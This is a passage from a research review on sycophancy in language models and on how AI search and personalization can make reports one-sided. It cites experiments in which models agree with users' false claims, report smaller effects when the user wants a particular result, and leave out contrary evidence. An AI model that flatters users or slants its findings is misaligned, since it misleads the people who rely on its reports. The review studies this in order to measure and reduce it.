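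The case fits the account based on ratings, but it does not isolate the cause because the update combined several changes, including some to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### How much do raters prefer agreement?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. A preference for answers that agree is a problem mainly when the user's claim needs correcting. To separate these cases, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade the answers in three collections of human ratings. The model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

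| Collection of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters imagining they were the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

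The last column shows the share of preferred answers that agreed more minus the share that agreed less. Raters slightly preferred agreement overall, often most strongly where agreement was appropriate. But real users in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, while the raters in Community Alignment slightly disfavoured it. This may be because people judge differently when the claim is their own, but the collections also differ in their questions and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even ratings that reward agreement only with valid claims might teach a model to agree in general.

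Companies also use language models as judges in training, and these judges can introduce a preference for agreement that no person expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write a judge's scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

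The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from judges that followed such rules. For each of 20 values, they trained one version to favour the value and another to favour its opposite. The versions that favoured the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce this difference. With 20 random values, the rate was higher for some and lower for others. A model trained on scores from a judge whose rules promoted no particular value still agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so the wording of the rules accounts for only a small part of the behaviour.

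Training language models to be warm may have a similar side effect. In a 2026 *Nature* article cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed that it can make models less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Agreement without a wish to please

A model might also side with its user because it is continuing the user's text. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that AI assistants could attribute correctly, then sent 300 requests that named the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often analyzed the poem as the work of the poet the user had named. Essays about a poem rarely dispute who wrote it, so a model trained to predict text would tend to accept the user's premise. This could explain some of the sycophancy that exists before reinforcement learning, but so could the examples of good answers used earlier in training.

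Or the model may treat the user's view as an instruction. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Allen and Peterson created medical price records for 50 fictional hospitals, 18 of which had merged with others. They made prices rise after the mergers, by an average of 4.17% across all departments by the end of the period. Fourteen models analysed the data in response to three versions of the request. The neutral version was "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the second, the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices, and in the third, that they did not.

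With a second version of the data about shops, this produced 2,160 analyses. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models under the neutral wording, but all four reported a much smaller price rise when the user wanted to show that there was none. Newer models tended to be more accurate and to shift more toward the result the user wanted.

Allen and Peterson measured the shift by dividing the fall in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. If a model reports a rise of 2% under the neutral wording and 0.5% under pressure, the shift is (2 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 75%. A model that finds no price rise under either wording counts as perfectly steady, so some weaker models may look more independent than they are. This would exaggerate the trade-off between accuracy and steadiness.

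Allen and Peterson consider the objection that the models were only being helpful. They reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings charitably or suggest other analyses, but its estimate should stay the same. Their reply is persuasive when a model reports the lower figure as its finding. But "Use the attached dataset to show this effect" is an instruction to argue a case, and a model may have obeyed it without any tendency to flatter. The experiment does not include requests that only mention a belief, such as an analyst writing "I suspect that the company is hiding losses," so its results may not apply to them.

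### How far today's models agree

Rates of sycophancy vary widely between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users made doubtful or false claims. When the models had no other information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The models spanned several generations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, and companies have since released newer ones.

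The way a user talks also affects how often models agree inappropriately. Across the 14 models, the rate averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Stored information about a user can raise the rate further.

Models seem to agree more readily on personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models with requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

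These rates count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected what the user did. The typical model gave such a reply to 885 of 3,027 general requests for advice, so the figures do not mean that half of all replies were sycophantic.

Competition between AI companies has not clearly made models more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

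### Do users want an assistant that agrees?

People generally prefer an assistant that takes their side to one that tells them they are wrong. In one of three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. Participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

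These experiments did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, but not that they prefer endorsement to a balanced answer.

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), described in Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. The experiment covered a single conversation on one kind of topic, and people who feel they have learned more may not make better decisions.

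The similarity between the default model and an agreeing one may not hold for politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues ran experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people and four language models. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that in these experiments, explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable chatbots sometimes shifted attitudes, but standard models had no effect.

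People also seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a standard chatbot with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Existing assistants may already agree about as much as most users want.

### From verdicts to evidence

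Most of these researchers measured whether a model agreed with or praised the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that definitions of sycophancy vary widely, from agreeing with false claims to endorsing what someone did in a personal conflict. Few of these definitions cover which information an assistant shows.

| Study | What the researchers scored | What it reveals about the choice of evidence |
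|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Whether answers and feedback followed the user's view | Nothing direct |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Whether the reply challenged a claim that needed correcting | A little, since leaving out a relevant concern counts as one type of reply |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether the reply affirmed the user's action | In a side analysis, whether replies mentioned the other person's perspective |
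| Allen and Peterson | The size of the reported effect | Whether the model changed its methods, though not its data |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Which arguments the chatbot raised | The choice of arguments, though not of documents |

A model's score for agreeing with users does not measure how it selects evidence. A model can keep finding contrary documents and still give in to the user, as Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to do. A model could also rarely agree inappropriately and still fail to show the analyst the auditor's letter.

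The two faults may still have a common cause. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, replies that endorsed the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. One-sided content can therefore accompany agreement, but the researchers had made these replies endorse the user, so the experiments don't show that ordinary assistants select evidence this way.

Conlon and Schwardmann provide more direct evidence. They gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. It gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones.

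Yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had expected the opposite. Decisions with a correct answer also became slightly more accurate, probably because even a slanted conversation gave people facts and opposing arguments they had not considered. The chatbot with extra instructions to be sycophantic had a gap of 59 points between supporting and opposing arguments, and it brought people's views together less.

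A slanted assistant can thus be better than no assistant but worse than a balanced one. These participants knew the whole decision problem before they talked to the chatbot, so they could check its arguments against what they knew. The analyst with 400 files, who depends on the assistant for the facts, has less protection.

Training on ratings may also be less effective at preventing omissions than false statements. A rater is no more likely than the analyst to notice that the auditor's letter is missing. The rater would then score the three-sentence summary highly for accuracy, and perhaps for fitting the user's view, without penalizing the omission. This is an inference from how ratings work, and researchers could test it by asking people to rate the same pairs of summaries with and without a list of the documents each one left out.

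## At which steps does AI search become one-sided?

When a summary leaves out the auditor's letter, the assistant may have run searches that missed it, found it but not opened it, or read it but not mentioned it. The analyst gets the same summary in all three cases, but an engineer would have to fix a different part of the system for each.

An AI search system writes queries, ranks the matching documents, chooses which to open, decides when to stop and then writes an answer. Suppose the analyst asks, "What shows that the company is hiding losses?" This is a leading question because it assumes that the company is hiding losses. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) grades such wording on five levels: a neutral question, a tentative belief, a clear assumption that supporting evidence exists, a request for an article supporting the claim, and a demand for one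 with citations. The analyst's question is on the third level. Prompts at the top two levels openly request one side of the case, so the user may want a one-sided answer.

### How often the finished reports are one-sided

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public AI search systems, including several deep research agents. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

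A language model split each answer into statements and helped to grade it on eight measures. Two of these apply only to debate questions: whether the answer is one-sided, and whether it is both one-sided and highly confident. The other six are the shares of:

- statements that are relevant to the question
- listed sources that the answer never cites
- relevant statements that no listed source supports
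- listed sources that the answer needs to support its statements
- citations that are accurate
- possible accurate citations that the answer includes.

| Deep research system | One-sided answers | One-sided and highly confident | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | about 124 |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | about 24 |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | about 7 |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | about 3 |
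| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | about 5 |

The last column estimates the number of relevant statements per answer by multiplying each system's average number of statements by its share of relevant ones. These figures suggest a problem with the measure, which counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. An answer with no statements for either side therefore also counted as one-sided. The two systems with the fewest relevant statements had the highest rates of one-sided answers, which may partly reflect how little they said about the question. A lack of relevant statements can't explain the result for GPT-5, because its long reports had plenty of room for a contrary statement.

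The rates also cover only leading questions, with no neutral versions for comparison, so they don't show how much the wording contributed. However, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5 deep research gave a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of a question.

These results date from 27 August 2025, and companies have since released newer systems. Two audits, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), examined queries, sources and citations, but did not measure whether answers covered both sides of a question. Researchers can't tell from finished answers alone which step made them one-sided, so they have to record or control the steps separately.

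### Writing the query

A chatbot rarely searches for the user's exact words. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations between 613 people and ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, along with records of the searches. Nearly 80% of the users' messages were longer than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 15. About 80% of the terms in the models' first queries appeared in the conversation history and about 30% in the latest message, with some terms appearing in both. A suspicion that a user mentioned several messages earlier could therefore enter the query.

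Later queries took more of their terms from earlier search results and added names, dates and places. If the first results are about the manager's email, the next query may be about the manager. Amani and colleagues did not score the queries for slant, so their records show how a user's belief could enter a search but not how often it does.

An experiment on automatic fact-checking shows that slanted wording can change what a system finds. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) used a system in which a language model, Llama 3.1, writes an imaginary article about a claim. The system then searches for real text that resembles this article. For each of 500 claims, they had the model write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides.

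They compared the results using Jaccard similarity, the number of documents that two searches share divided by the number of different documents in both together. It was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting articles, and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced ones. Bakke and Heggelund describe this as about half of the evidence being unique to each perspective. But if two lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.42 means that they share about 59% of their documents:

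share in common = 2 × 0.42 ÷ (1 + 0.42) ≈ 0.59

The system's final verdicts on the claims changed little, perhaps because the searches still found much of the same evidence. Llama 3.1 also sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it treated as false, which tilted the search towards evidence against the claim. The slant in this experiment came from an explicit instruction, which is stronger than a leading question.

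Evidence is mixed on whether a user's own hypothesis makes AI search one-sided. The two OpenAI models that Xiao and Yu tested found far fewer contrary documents after the user suggested a wrong answer, but the search tool matched keywords, which favored queries that repeated the user's words. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) used a search tool that compares meanings instead. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, searched about 100,000 documents for the answers to 100 hard questions, with or without a wrong guess already in the conversation.

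The wrong guess did not make the models less likely to find the right pages. With the guess, Qwen3.5 found 51.4% of the pages containing the answer, compared with 50.4% without it. Nemotron found 31.4% with the guess and 24.6% without it. Adding the guess changed the list of pages no more than repeating the search without it. A hypothesis in the conversation can narrow a search, but whether it does seems to depend on the model, the search tool and perhaps the kind of question.

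### Ranking by similarity

To compare meanings, a search system turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model has learned to assign so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the query and ranks documents by how closely their numbers match. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

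Here a and b are the two lists, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have a simple meaning. Suppose instead that an embedding has only two, one for how much a text is about concealment and one for how much it is about accounting.

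| Text | Concealment | Accounting | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What shows that the company is hiding losses?" | 4 | 3 | – |
| A former employee complains that the accounts look better than the business | 3 | 4 | 0.96 |
| The auditor confirms that the write-down is in the right quarter | 0 | 5 | 0.60 |
| A spokesperson says that the company is not hiding losses | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |

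The complaint ranks above the auditor's letter because it is about the same subject as the question. The spokesperson's denial ranks higher still, because these two numbers measure what a text is about, not which side it takes. Similarity therefore favours documents that discuss the matter in the user's terms, whether or not they support the user's belief. Strong evidence against that belief often doesn't use those terms. The auditor, for example, had probably never heard of the suspicion and so had no reason to mention it.

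The ranking matters because the language model may receive only the top few passages. For *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (2026), Salari, Delfino and colleagues built a system that gave the model the top three passages to answer questions about COVID-19 treatments.

Many systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the query and each passage together. It can account for words such as "not", but it still usually judges relevance. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested re-rankers on 2,728 questions that contained a misconception. For each question, at least one of the first 100 passages contained the fact needed to correct the misconception. A method designed to promote corrective evidence included such facts in its top five passages as often as a standard re-ranker did in its top ten.

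Ordinary re-ranking can thus leave corrections lower than necessary. But this result comes from comparing two ranking methods, not a leading question with a neutral one, so it doesn't show how much the misconception itself pushed the corrections down. The mechanism at this step is clear, but there is little direct evidence of how large the effect is.

### Choosing what to open

A search tool typically shows an agent the title and a short preview of each result. The agent can take only a limited number of actions, so it may never read a document that the search found.

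The order of search results can strongly affect a model's answer. Xiao and Yu gave ten models a first page of search results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. The models could search or open documents only three times in total. Placing the document supporting the wrong answer above the one supporting the right answer raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. Missing responses made the result for the tenth unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full, without having to search, order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten.

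Some models went wrong because they didn't open the right document. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. Opening the right document helped MiniMax M2.5 much less. That model opened it in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

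A user's hypothesis can also affect which documents a model opens. When the user suggested a wrong answer, contrary documents appeared in Qwen3-Next's search results only 9.5 points less often, but the model was 32.5 points less likely to open one. This is direct evidence that a model can favor documents that confirm the user's belief when choosing what to open, although only one of the nine models that Xiao and Yu could compare showed this so clearly. The previews in their experiment often revealed the answer a document supported, which would make contrary documents easier to avoid.

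An agent may not read an important page even when it is the top result. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer first in the results for about 25 questions. The agents opened a document with the decisive evidence in 36% to 46% of these searches, compared with 8% to 32% when the researchers left the results alone.

### Deciding when to stop

An agent that stops when the evidence looks convincing can produce a one-sided report even if it picks its documents at random. Suppose that half of a large collection supports the analyst's suspicion and half counts against it. An agent that always reads ten documents will find at least two more supporting documents than contrary ones 38% of the time. If it stops as soon as the supporting documents lead by two, and otherwise reads all ten, it ends with such a lead 55% of the time.

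Early stopping would matter most in short searches, and ordinary searches are short. In the conversations Amani and colleagues collected, the average number of queries per message that led to a search ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok.

The experiment by Pagadala and colleagues found no sign that a wrong guess in the conversation made agents stop searching early. Qwen3.5 averaged 14.8 searches with a wrong guess and 15.2 without it, while Nemotron averaged 8.7 and 8.4. Qwen3.5 stopped somewhat sooner when the guess was correct (13.3 searches). But the test was limited to difficult questions with a single answer, such as a name, so it was clear when the answer was still missing. A question about hidden losses has no such clear end point, because an agent could write a plausible report after reading three documents. Stopping too soon therefore remains a plausible cause of one-sided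 reports, but there is no direct evidence that a user's hypothesis leads to it.

### Writing the summary

The model may read the auditor's letter and still give it little weight. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with wrong suggestions from the user, MiniMax M2.5 repeated the user's answer in 45% of the trials in which it had opened a contrary document. GLM-5 did so in 25%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%, and three other Claude models in at most 1%. A user's hypothesis can distort the answer even after the search has found contrary evidence, though again only in some models.

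Other studies of this step don't include a user who already holds a view, but they show how a model could make an existing imbalance worse. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 web documents that answered them one way or the other. Naphade first recorded a model's answer without evidence, then gave the model up to ten passages that contradicted that answer. Some sets contained different documents, and others only paraphrases of a single document.

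All four models changed their answers 6 to 12 percentage points more often after reading the paraphrases than after reading the different documents. A rational reader would do the opposite, since repeated reports from one source count only once, as with the briefs on Iraq. Some of the difference may reflect the quality of the passages, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents came straight from the web and most contained only weak evidence. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen one document on each side.

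The order of the passages had a smaller effect. When Naphade gave models one passage for each side, they were more likely to keep their original answer if the passage supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 3.5%. A search that ranks supporting documents first could therefore give them slightly more weight in the answer.

Asking the model which evidence mattered is not a reliable check. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, it was right for only 26% of questions. Citations are also incomplete. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite.

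In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) examined which source facts language models include in their answers. They gave the models 1,907 questions about American news, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. They labelled a fact as slanted, even if it was true, when only one of the three articles gave it and including it could sway readers.

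Llama 2 7B repeated 55% to 60% of the slanted facts from each political side, compared with about 48% of the other facts, though Lai and colleagues averaged these figures over different sets of questions. Evidence that models favour one side is weaker. Four models repeated slanted facts from the right more often than those from the centre, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but chance could explain the gap in each model. Several newer models repeated slanted facts from the centre most often. The labels are also uncertain, because human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted.

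An answer can also take on the slant of the retrieved material. Salari and colleagues found that answers about COVID-19 treatments resembled the outlook of the articles the models received. This is unsurprising, since the standard instructions told the models to use only those articles.

An answer can also sound more certain than the evidence justifies. Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real Google queries on 11 topics to several systems. The model GPT-4o-mini used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched the web than when it answered from memory. Google's AI Overviews used 60% fewer than GPT-4o-mini did without search, but they run on a different model, so search may not explain the difference.

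Tentative words declined more than confident ones, so the balance shifted towards confidence. Huang and colleagues say that confident language survived, but words such as "always" and "definitely" also became rarer, by about 30% and 50%. They compared answers with each other, not summaries with their sources, so the result doesn't prove that the summaries dropped doubts their sources had expressed.

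The systems also varied widely in the sources they chose. Only about 40 of the 100 websites that GPT-4o-mini cited most were also among the 100 most frequent in ordinary Google results (a Jaccard similarity of 0.25). Social media made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13.4% of ordinary Google results. Google's AI Overviews drew 13.8 points less on cited sources with a negative tone than on the other sources they cited. A system that does this might underuse bad news about a company, whatever the analyst suspected. Huang and colleagues did not study users' beliefs or political slant, so these differences between systems are not evidence that a system selects sources to match its user's beliefs.

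### The user's hypothesis and the model's own guess

A model may also form its own hypothesis. It might guess from memory that the company is hiding losses and then defend that guess, even if the analyst asked a neutral question. Xiao and Yu had models state an initial guess before they searched, and found smaller and less consistent effects than when the user suggested a wrong answer. But the models' guesses differed in content from the user's suggestions, and some may have been right, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who made the guess.

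Pagadala and colleagues recorded wrong answers that four models had given from memory, then put each one back into the conversation in two ways. In one version, it appeared as the model's own confident answer. In the other, the user was certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The models could not search, but they received passages that contained the correct answer.

| Model | Change in accuracy after its own confident answer | Change in accuracy when the user insisted |
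|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Gemma | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |

An insistent user did more harm than the model's own earlier answer. But the wording also changed with the speaker, so a request for confirmation may matter as much as who makes it. Nemotron usually adopted the wrong answer, whereas gpt-oss, when it lost a correct answer, more often declined to answer (34 cases) than repeated the user's claim (19 cases).

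An unproductive early line of search can keep a model from switching to a better one, even when nobody has stated an answer. Xiao and Yu gave nine models a record of ten unproductive search steps and checked whether they then moved to a more useful line of search. Qwen3-Next did so in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models showed smaller drops, of between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points. Whether the record was described as the model's own work or another assistant's made no detectable difference. The effect therefore seems to come from the content of the earlier searches and not from a bias toward the model's own work.

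### Can a search agent recover from an early error?

Agents can recover from a wrong guess, but finding better evidence is often not enough. Pagadala and colleagues left a wrong guess in the conversation and increased the number of results per search from five to twenty. The agents found 8.6 points more of the pages that contained the answer, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

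The two agents also failed at different steps. Qwen3.5 gave the wrong guess as its answer to ten of the 100 questions. In eight of those cases, its search had found a page with the right answer, but it opened that page in only three. Nemotron gave the wrong guess 21 times, and its search had not found a page with the right answer in any of those cases. Better ranking might help Nemotron, whereas Qwen3.5 mainly needed to open the pages it had already found.

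In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions, Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage directly into the conversation instead of leaving the models to find it. Compared with an irrelevant passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 44 of 50 attempts, with or without the wrong guess. In 19 of 51 attempts, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer, although it had the decisive passage from the start.

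## Does personalization make the selection worse?

In most of the experiments so far, the user's hypothesis was in the same conversation as the question. An assistant with a memory may already have the hypothesis from an earlier conversation. Suppose our analyst tells the assistant in May about the suspicion of hidden losses, then starts a new conversation in July and asks for a neutral summary of the company's files. The request contains no opinion, but the model may still receive a note about the suspicion from the earlier conversation.

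### How an assistant comes to know the user's views

Users supply some of this information themselves. ChatGPT, for example, has a settings box where people can describe themselves, and it applies these custom instructions to every conversation. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from eighty people, 96% of which the system had created without an explicit instruction from the user. The memories covered people's goals, intentions and beliefs as well as facts, and 28% contained information that European law classifies as sensitive. Yet according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), ChatGPT should avoid remembering details such as a person's health unless the person asks it to.

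Users can't easily predict what the system will store. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, repeated a set of political statements to ChatGPT up to ten times, but it stored none of them. When they discussed abortion with it, it saved a long note on the user's views after eight messages. It then immediately stored a one-line remark about diversity programmes.

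A system may also store guesses about the user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another language model judged 35% to 49% of each model's claims about the person to be stereotypes or inventions. Some of these tasks invite guessing, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. In a pilot with two invented people, most models kept adding guesses to their memory. Several almost never removed one, but their instructions told them to preserve earlier entries.

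Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe how a memory then affects an answer:

M = Extract(D)

R(q) = Retrieve(q, M)

y = G(q, R(q))

The system extracts memories from the user's past conversations. When the user asks a new question, it retrieves the memories closest to it in meaning, and the model generates an answer from the question and those memories. A question about the company's files would therefore retrieve the note about hidden losses, because the two are on the same topic.

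The retrieved note becomes part of the prompt, where it can influence every later step, from the search queries to the summary. The user often can't see the note, though some designs are more open. The software developer Willison points out that users could see when Claude's memory feature searched past conversations. A search service could also use a profile directly in its ranking formula, as social media feeds do with past behaviour.

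The user may never notice that personalization has shaped an answer. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Your Chatbot has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* (2026), the AI scientist Josh Joseph imagines someone who mentions money worries to a chatbot in passing. Weeks later, the chatbot steers that person towards higher-paying jobs instead of ones that might suit them better.

### Adapting the form and adapting the evidence

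Tailoring a summary to its reader is often useful. Suppose a patient who distrusts a drug asks for a summary of a systematic review, a study that gathers and assesses all the trials on a question. The review found that the drug prevents two strokes for every 100 people who take it for five years, that it causes muscle pain in one in 100, and that the trials were too short to show whether it prolongs life.

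An assistant could adapt the form of the summary without changing any of these findings, for example by explaining what a stroke is, skipping the statistical methods and keeping to 150 words. If it left out the stroke results because the patient distrusts the drug, it would change the evidence the patient sees.

The case is hard because the patient may reasonably care most about side effects, and every sentence on muscle pain leaves less room for strokes. One possible rule is that the patient's questions can add detail, but the patient's opinion can't remove a main finding, its size or its uncertainty. A second patient who trusts the drug should then learn the same finding, size and uncertainty from the same review. Order and emphasis are harder to judge. A summary that opens with muscle pain and ends with strokes may leave a different impression from one that does the reverse, even if both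 contain all the evidence.

In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly define personalization as covering how a summary explains health information, but not which information is medically relevant to the patient. However, they also asked readers to rate whether a summary focused on what mattered most to them, and a model could improve that rating by including different findings.

### Personalized summaries of medical reviews

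Chan and colleagues recruited 50 Americans without medical training to read six summaries each. Experts had written the first three for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews. For three other reviews, participants asked a chatbot at least three questions before reading a new summary that a language model had tailored to those questions.

People understood the personalized summaries better than the expert ones, scoring an average of 9.83 out of 12 compared with 9.03. They also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, with the largest gain in how well the summaries explained unfamiliar ideas (4.27 versus 3.82 out of 5). But the ratings did not correlate with comprehension, so a reader's satisfaction is not a reliable sign that a summary has informed them.

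Personalization may not explain the whole improvement. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped with the personalized ones, which were also shorter (285 words on average, compared with 398). Participants had also already discussed the review with a chatbot.

The model's instructions also included the comprehension questions and required the summary to contain whatever a careful reader would need to answer them. Readers could answer the questions from the expert summaries too, but the experts had not written with the questions in mind. Because most of the questions were about the purpose and results of the review, requiring the answers would also have kept the main findings in the model's summary. The experiment therefore mostly tested a change of form, and we can learn little from it about a model that is free to leave findings out.

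The conversations before the summary had no such safeguard. Thirteen people scored lower with personalization, and Chan and colleagues read the conversations of the five who scored more than one point lower. In one, about health programmes in childcare centres, the chatbot described what such programmes often include, although the review found little or no effect on children's diet or activity. The participant then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another person asked only what certain terms meant and later missed questions about the results. These are few cases, and some of the declines may be due to chance.

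Chan and colleagues then compared five models using several methods of personalization. One gave the model a list of the reader's survey answers, including their age, education and trust in various sources. Another turned those answers into a short first-person life story. Four more used earlier reading by the same person or by people with similar profiles. The table shows how often the summaries reinforced bias.

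| Model | No personalization | List of survey answers | First-person story | Earlier reading (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% to 0.3% |

The zeros for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 offer limited reassurance. Chan and colleagues counted a summary as reinforcing bias if it introduced or strengthened a biased portrayal of a protected group. That criterion doesn't depend on whether the reader distrusts a treatment. GPT-5.2 also judged the summaries, including its own, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 60% of the summaries they checked.

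Personalization also made the background explanations that models added to their summaries less well supported. The researchers scored these explanations by giving a full point for each claim that excerpts from the medical database PubMed supported and half a point for partial support. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.64 without personalization, 0.51 with the list of survey answers and 0.49 with the story. Every personalization method lowered the score for every model. An unsupported claim could still be true, because the judge saw only five excerpts.

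Claims about the review itself were more reliable. GPT-5.2's score on these claims fell from 0.98 without personalization to 0.95 with the list and 0.92 with the story. But as with other measures of faithfulness, a summary that left out the strokes could still get a perfect score.

### Memory and agreement

Most research on memory in AI models has examined their answers rather than their choice of evidence. *PersistBench* (2026), for example, defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which a user's stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should be neutral and factual.

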